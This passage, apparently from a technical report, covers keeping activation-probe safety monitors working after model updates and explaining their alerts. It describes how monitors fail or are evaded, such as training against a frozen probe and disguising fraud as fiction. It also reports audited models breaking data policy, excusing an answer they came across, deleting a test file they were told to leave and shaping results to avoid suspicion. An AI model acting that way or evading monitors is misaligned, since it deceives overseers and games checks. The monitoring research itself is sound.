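The two-dimensional monitor from earlier has T = 1, μ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 0.5, which gives 2.3% false positives. If an update raises the mean to 0.3, the rate becomes 8.1%. If the standard deviation also rises to 0.6, the rate becomes 12.2%, more than five times the original. If the harmful scores change in the same way, AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.991.

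Shire and Kim used this formula as a test that needs only stored benign prompts. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the test flagged 92% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and 10% of the others. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

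Movement within the probe's null space doesn't change its score, which helps explain why some training does much more damage than other training. In one LoRA run, 25 steps on general instructions moved the average benign activation by 29 units, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single coordinate. Only about 0.04 units of that movement lay along the probe's direction. The same number of steps on safety data moved it by 51 units, with about 2.1 units along that direction. At the worst layer, the false positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training.

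Both movements were almost entirely in the null space, but they were so long that their small components along the probe's direction ruined the threshold. The movement after safety training was also more closely aligned with that direction than a random change would be. Its cosine was 0.041, compared with an average absolute cosine of 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. High dimension therefore protects a safety monitor less from safety training than from unrelated changes.

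Shire and Kim repaired the monitor simply by running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and moving the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. This brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine results where they report it. Recall may not return to its old level, because it now depends on how well the scores separate the classes in the new model. For the Mistral chat model, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

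The prompts must be known to be benign. Shire and Kim also tried moving the threshold so that it flagged the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. This worked while the traffic stayed the same, but when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the rule adjusted the threshold for the extra attacks as if the model had changed.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

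Moving the threshold can't help if the update has mixed up the ranking of the scores. The operator can then try realignment, which uses pairs of activations and no labels:

1. Collect a varied set of texts that will play no part in the final test.
2. Run every text through both versions of the model. Record the old activation h_i and the new activation h′_i at the same layer and token.
3. Fit a matrix A and an offset c that turn each new activation into its old counterpart.
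4. Apply the frozen probe to the result, so that the score becomes w·(Ah′ + c) + b.
5. Check the repaired monitor on labelled examples.

Duan doesn't specify how to fit A. One common choice, which Shire and Kim tried, is ridge regression. It minimises

Σ_i ‖h_i − (Ah′_i + c)‖² + λ‖A‖²

where the second term keeps the entries of A small. Orthogonal alignment, the method from brain–computer interfaces, instead restricts A to rotations and reflections. Without such limits A has a great deal of freedom. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, it has almost 13 million entries. With fewer texts than dimensions, many different matrices would fit the pairs perfectly, so the operator needs thousands of texts or a strong penalty.

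Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer and tested the maps on 216 cells. In 105 cells, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111, including 51 for personal data and 27 for harmful requests.

The standard for a successful repair was lenient. A probe passed if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so one that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 would pass before any repair. Duan reports recoveries well above this standard for the two most fragile properties. Personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and probes for harmful requests returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

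Two controls tested whether an arbitrary map would also repair the probes. One used a random orthogonal matrix, and the other fitted the map to shuffled pairs, matching each new activation with the old activation of a different text. Both made the probes much worse. The shuffled pairs have the same overall distributions as the real ones, so their failure shows that the repair depends on pairing activations from the same text.

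In a separate check on 42 cells, Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations with the original labels and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. An operator who has kept the labelled examples can therefore refit the probes instead of realigning. Realignment is more useful when the labels are gone or scarce, or when many monitors read the same layer, because one map works for all of them.

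In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined what kind of map is necessary, using small models trained from scratch on artificial stories, with 256-dimensional activations. Probes for facts such as a character's name fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with an offset, fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs, fully restored the probes in all three of these cases. This kind of map also worked in six cases between models trained from different random starting weights.

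Dingeto then restricted the map to a rotation, which recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64, which acts through 16 to 64 independent directions. Only one of the three cases in this comparison involved further training, and a small model still learning its task probably changes more than a finished model does in a routine update. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an update only rotates the activations.

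A flexible map can also leave the false positive rate far from its target. Shire and Kim applied realignment to 27 combinations of update and dataset in which AUROC had held up. AUROC stayed high after realignment, but the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, the more flexible map, and in 13 with orthogonal alignment.

One plausible reason is that ridge regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, which changes the spread of the scores. In the two-dimensional example, reducing the standard deviation of the benign scores from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut false positives at the old threshold from 2.3% to 0.6%. A rotation avoids shrinking the activations but can't undo a stretch. The operator needs to set the threshold again after applying whichever map they use.

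### When a map is not enough

Realignment and refitting both assume that the new activations still contain the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The rest of the information may have disappeared or taken a form that a linear probe can't read.

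Dingeto produced a clearer loss in Pythia-160M, a small language model, by first training it to keep certain words easy to read from its activations. When training continued without that extra objective, even newly fitted probes lost most of their advantage within 250 steps. One probe's accuracy at identifying which of 64 words had appeared at a certain position fell from 99% to 32%, and was 17% after 2,000 steps. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones cannot restore information that the new ones lack.

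A readout can also fail when training optimises against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained with a probe's score as the objective. When the probe was frozen, the activations of harmful and harmless replies both moved to the harmless side of its boundary. The probe stopped flagging harmful replies, although the model still produced them and their activations remained separable from those of harmless replies. A frozen monitor that combined 16 directions non-linearly also failed, so reading more directions did not prevent the problem.

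Probes that the researchers kept refitting followed the change, and their directions turned by up to about 90°. New linear probes on the final models separated harmful from harmless replies with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 originally. For dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

This encouraging result is the closest evidence here on whether a deception signal survives an update. But those probes learned from cases where the model was told to deceive. On MASK, where the model contradicts its beliefs under pressure, the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

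### A procedure for each update

The operator has to prepare before the update, because some of the necessary comparisons require the old model. The stored material should include:

- the monitor's weights, threshold and any rescaling of its inputs, with the layer, token positions, prompt format, batch size and numerical precision;
- benign texts that resemble real traffic, including long conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous;
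- labelled examples of each form of the property, kept apart from the examples used to fit the monitor;
- several thousand varied texts, which need no labels, for realignment;
- the old model's activations and scores on all of these, or the old model itself.

The activations fill only 82 megabytes per layer if the monitor reads one token per text, assuming 10,000 texts, 4,096 dimensions and two bytes per number. If the monitor reads every token, keeping the old model may be easier than storing the activations.

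The set of benign texts should be larger than the 1,000 that Shire and Kim used. At a 1% false positive rate, a monitor flags about 10 texts in 1,000, and chance often changes that count by three or more. With 10,000 texts, it flags about 100, give or take 10. A larger set also reduces the effect of a few harmful texts left in by mistake, since a 1% threshold on 1,000 texts depends on roughly the ten highest scores.

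After the update, the operator runs the stored texts through the new model with the same format and numerical precision as before. Keeping the text fixed separates changes in the activations from changes in what the model writes. The operator then compares the false positive rate at the old threshold, recall on each form of the property, AUROC, and the individual verdicts with the results from before the update.

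| Result on the stored texts | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC holds, but false positives change | The scores have shifted or spread | Set the threshold again on benign texts |
| AUROC or recall falls, and realignment restores it | The signal has moved | Keep the map and set the threshold again |
| Realignment falls short, but a new probe works | The map misses part of the change | Replace the probe and set a new threshold |
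| A new probe also falls short | The signal is weaker at this layer, or the labels no longer apply | Try other layers and collect new labels |

Whether a repair is good enough should depend on recall at the monitor's working false positive rate. Duan's limit of a 0.05 loss in AUROC is too loose, because a monitor can stay within it and still lose much of its recall, as the high-stakes probes did. Every fine-tuned release needs the full procedure, but a quantized release may need only the rerun, as long as the monitor's false positive rate and recall don't get worse.

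Operators who realign a monitor repeatedly should map each new model version directly to the original. Errors build up when maps between successive versions are chained together, as they did in brain–computer interfaces.

The operator also has to test the monitor on replies written by the new model. Old labels that describe the text, such as whether a request is harmful, remain valid, but those that describe the model may not. If the update changed what the model knows, a false statement that was a lie from the old model could be an honest mistake from the new one. A deception monitor therefore needs some new labels after any update that may have changed the model's knowledge or its reasons to deceive, even if realignment has restored every score on the old transcripts. Until those labels are ready, the operator can send a larger share of traffic to a text-only classifier, whose scores don't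 depend on the updated model's activations.

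## Explaining why the monitor raised an alert

Even a well-maintained monitor gives a reviewer only a score. If it flags a reply from a model that handles insurance claims, the reviewer needs to know what the monitor detected and whether harmless replies have triggered it in the same way before. The reviewer also needs to know whether the detected signal helped cause the reply. A direction can separate lies from honest answers without affecting what the model does, so an alert based on it may be correct without explaining the model's behaviour.

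The choice of what to read affects all three answers:

| Reviewer's need | Named feature | Fitted direction | Length within a subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was detected | A label, and texts that activate the feature | The property that the training labels marked | A large activation somewhere in the subspace |
| Known false alarm | Harmless texts that activate the feature | Past alerts, after splitting the score over features | Past alerts at nearby positions |
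| Causal role | Suppress the feature and watch the output | Change the activation along the direction | Change the activation within the subspace |

One advantage of a subspace is that its k coordinates help a reviewer find similar past cases, since two alerts with the same score can lie in different parts of it. The reviewer can't tell from the coordinates what those cases have in common.

### Why a subspace is hard to name

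The obvious way to explain a subspace is to label its axes, but the same subspace has infinitely many sets of axes. If the columns of U are one set, then for any rotation R the columns of UR are another, and the monitor's score is identical:

‖(UR)ᵀh‖ = ‖RᵀUᵀh‖ = ‖Uᵀh‖

Suppose someone has labelled the two axes of a plane "concealment" and "pressure", and an activation has coordinates (3, 4). The alert seems to combine both concepts. If we rotate the axes by 53°, the activation still has length 5, but its coordinates are now (5, 0), and the alert seems to involve only one concept, which is neither concealment nor pressure.

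Principal components avoid this ambiguity because they are ordered by variance, which is why Yoo and Skapars could ask a language model to describe them one at a time. But the variance depends on the texts, and when two components have nearly equal variance, a slightly different set of texts can rotate both axes substantially. A restricted fit doesn't have this problem, because the finished monitor reads a single direction.

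Even a good set of axes may not match the concepts the model uses. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gives the example of a model that represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace. Fifty directions stand for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length, and each animal is a combination of them. The model can still detect "elephant" with a dot product, because two random directions in fifty dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 (1/√50), and few animals appear at once.

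Some parts of this model look up facts about elephants, while others use size, for houses as well as animals. No single dictionary can list both kinds of concept with the right values, because the activation equals the sum of its animal features and also the sum of its attribute features. Adding up both gives twice the activation. Halving every value would correct the total, but then none of the values would match what the model's circuits read.

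One could object that the attributes are the real units, since this model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq replies that the elephant direction is still special because circuits read it, and those circuits would be very hard to recognise for someone who looked only at attributes. A fifty-dimensional deception subspace might likewise contain hundreds of specific concepts, such as forged receipts or false flattery, that wouldn't appear in any list of fifty axes.

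### Splitting a score over named features

A linear probe's score is easier to break down. With an SAE, h = Σ c_i f_i + r, where c_i is the activity of feature i, f_i is its decoder direction and r is whatever the features leave out. Taking the dot product with the probe's weights gives

w·h = Σ c_i (w·f_i) + w·r

Each feature therefore contributes its activity times its overlap with the probe. Suppose a deception probe raises an alert when w·h exceeds 3, and a reply scores 4. The numbers here are invented:

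| Feature | Activity c | Overlap w·f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 6 | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| Withholding information | 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Discussing money | 3 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Formal tone | 3 | −0.10 | −0.3 |
| Remainder | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

Role-play accounts for about two-thirds of the score, and without it the reply would score 1.3. The reviewer would first check whether the user had asked for a story, because the deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested also raised false alarms on fiction.

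The reviewer should also know how much each feature contributes on ordinary traffic. On a platform for interactive fiction, the role-play feature might have an average activity of 5, so its contribution above the average would be only (6 − 5) × 0.45 = 0.45. If the feature for withholding information is normally inactive, its entire contribution of 0.6 is above the average, which makes it the larger clue.

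This remedy is only partial, because a different SAE would split the same score differently and the remainder has no name. The remainder may also contain a lot of information the model uses. Bushnaq once estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. If most of an alert's score comes from the remainder, the split explains very little of the alert.

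The method works less well for length. Squaring the length produces a term for every pair of active features:

‖Uᵀh‖² = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j (Uᵀf_i)·(Uᵀf_j), leaving out the remainder

With ten active features, the score has ten terms for single features and 45 for pairs, and a pair's term can't be attributed to either feature alone. If the monitor instead takes the highest score from several linear probes, the reviewer can split the score of the probe that raised the alert among the individual features.

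### When an intervention confirms the wrong explanation

Splitting a score shows what the probe responded to, but the model may not have used that information. Researchers often test for a causal role with activation patching, in which they run a model on two inputs and copy all or part of an activation from one run into the other. If copying the component along one direction from a deceptive run makes an honest run deceptive, that direction seems to carry the decision to deceive.

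Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that this test can succeed on a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Patching from run A into run B along a unit vector v gives the activation

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

For the patch to work, the activation along v has to differ between the two runs, and changing it has to affect the output. These two properties can come from unrelated directions. One direction may be disconnected, meaning that it distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect anything later in the model. Another may be dormant, meaning that it can change the output but has the same value in both runs. A vector halfway between them has both properties.

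Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. For an input of 1, the hidden units hold (1, 0, 1). Patching from an input of 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes them to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input, even though it left the third unit, which normally carries the signal, unchanged.

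The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The experiment used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. Earlier work had found that the layer examined contributed little to this task.

Patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once the part of the direction that later layers can't read was removed. Copying the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. Widening the subspace to 100 dimensions didn't help, and made the effect a little stronger. Such a direction could be found even after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers.

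Another direction, in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model usually prefer the wrong name, and removing the disconnected part made little difference. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching the residual stream and checking the result in other ways.

### The reply and the state of the dispute

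Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a representation spread over many units will usually overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap doesn't show that a direction is false. In the three-unit network, they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Patching what is left moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the test would wrongly reject that direction.

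That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. If the vector is scaled back to length one, it restores the full output of 5. The remaining part of the supposedly illusory direction also does this when rescaled, so results from the small network don't establish that the test can distinguish the two.

The reply's criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. Patching the suspect direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several parts of a model can each contribute to one answer.

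*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) offers a way to measure the disagreement by comparing each learned direction with a patch that copies the whole state at the same place. This patch involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. For small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

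Patching a single direction learned by DAS often changed the model's answer more than patching the whole state did. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole final state. Most of these excesses disappeared when the researchers trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state patch instead of maximizing the effect. DAS also found directions that changed the output at 4,300 of the 4,630 places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, although most of these changes were small.

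Under some simplifying conditions, a direction computed as a difference between averages shows no excess, so a monitor built that way is less exposed to the problem than one trained to change the model's output. But the comparison measures only the size of an effect. In the three-unit network, the suspect direction and the whole state both move the output by 4, so the comparison would not reveal the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz say the comparison also doesn't show whether an excess is an illusion or a real but unused capacity of the network.

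Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, treat the 2023 illusion as a special case of a wider problem. A learned map can link two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output, even if the model normally uses both for other purposes. They trained such a map to find where Llama-3.1-8B represents carrying a one in two-digit addition. Interventions using the two dimensions it found changed the tens digit as intended. Yet removing those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as removing two random dimensions. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the result suggests that the model hardly needed those dimensions.

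Sutter and colleagues speculate that linear probes and SAE features could mislead in the same way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the danger more generally. An intervention can activate "hidden pathways", parts of a model that are inactive on natural inputs but influence its behaviour when active.

Before claiming that a monitored direction plays a causal role, a designer should therefore compare the effect of patching that direction with the effect of patching the whole state, and also test what happens when the direction is removed. A direction that fails these tests can still detect the property. In the three-unit network, the disconnected unit encodes the input perfectly. But because the output doesn't depend on that unit, further training could change it without changing the output, and a monitor that relied on it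 could fail without warning.

### What named features have added to audits

Anthropic has used named features to examine models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content". During training, this feature became more active on staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that a feature for "rationalism and AI safety" also grew stronger.

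The auditors then suppressed the first feature. The model mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved more. In one scenario, it normally refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the policy. The strongest effects in these audits were clearly larger than the effects of suppressing random features.

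The same features were poor detectors. In a set of 1,000 replies to staged scenarios, they predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance among the replies that didn't mention a test. A feature that helps to explain a model's behaviour can therefore still be a poor alarm. The opposite can be true of a disconnected direction, which may work well as an alarm without explaining the behaviour.

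In one case in Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the auditors learned something from features that a score would not have shown. The model had come across the correct answers to a task it was meant to solve. In its written reasoning, it described its actions as unintentional, but features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. The auditors took this as a sign that the model regarded its explanation as something of an excuse. When it later chose a confidence interval narrow enough to look good but not suspiciously narrow, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active.

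A deception score might also have been high at both points, but it could not have distinguished a dubious excuse from an attempt to look innocent. The features weren't the only evidence, though, because the model's written reasoning discussed how to avoid suspicion, and a second tool, which translates activations into sentences, produced a similar account.

Features can also help choose which transcripts to read. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception reached their 99th percentile. A doubtful feature label matters less here than in automatic blocking, because someone then reads the transcript.

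### When the label misleads

A feature's label can suggest more than the evidence supports. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same third-party summary, describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that was active when Mythos Preview proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The feature responds to words like "dishonest". Its activity may show that the model represented the workaround as wrong, but it doesn't show that the model felt guilty.

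A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most strongly, but an alert may involve much weaker activity with a different meaning. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on the language model BERT in which the texts that most activated a neuron suggested conflicting meanings in different datasets. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which neurons closely correlated with a concept had little or no effect on tasks that used it. Intervening on a feature or direction doesn't always settle what it represents. Anthropic could not rule out that its directions for recognising tests also represented something about ethical behaviour, which would make the effects of suppressing them much less informative.

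A missing label can also mislead a reviewer. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the auditors found no feature for awareness of being graded. The tool that produces sentences, however, mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for it. A reviewer who saw only the feature list could have concluded that grading played no part.

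The alternatives in that audit also had problems. A direction fitted to recognise tests gave noisy scores that agreed only weakly with the sentences, which may themselves be invented. The auditors were more confident in transcripts that both methods flagged.

A reviewer can test a feature's label, even a doubtful one, but an unlabelled position in a subspace gives them no comparable claim to test. If the label is "playing a character", for example, the reviewer can rewrite the flagged conversation without the role-play and check whether the feature's contribution disappears.

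The greatest risk is that an operator will close an alert about real harm because its feature label sounds harmless. Someone could present a real fraud as fiction, and the role-play feature would still contribute most to the score. Before dismissing such alerts as a group, the operator should have people review a random sample without seeing the feature labels. If 4 of 200 turn out to be real, automatic dismissal would discard about one real case for every 49 false alarms it removed.
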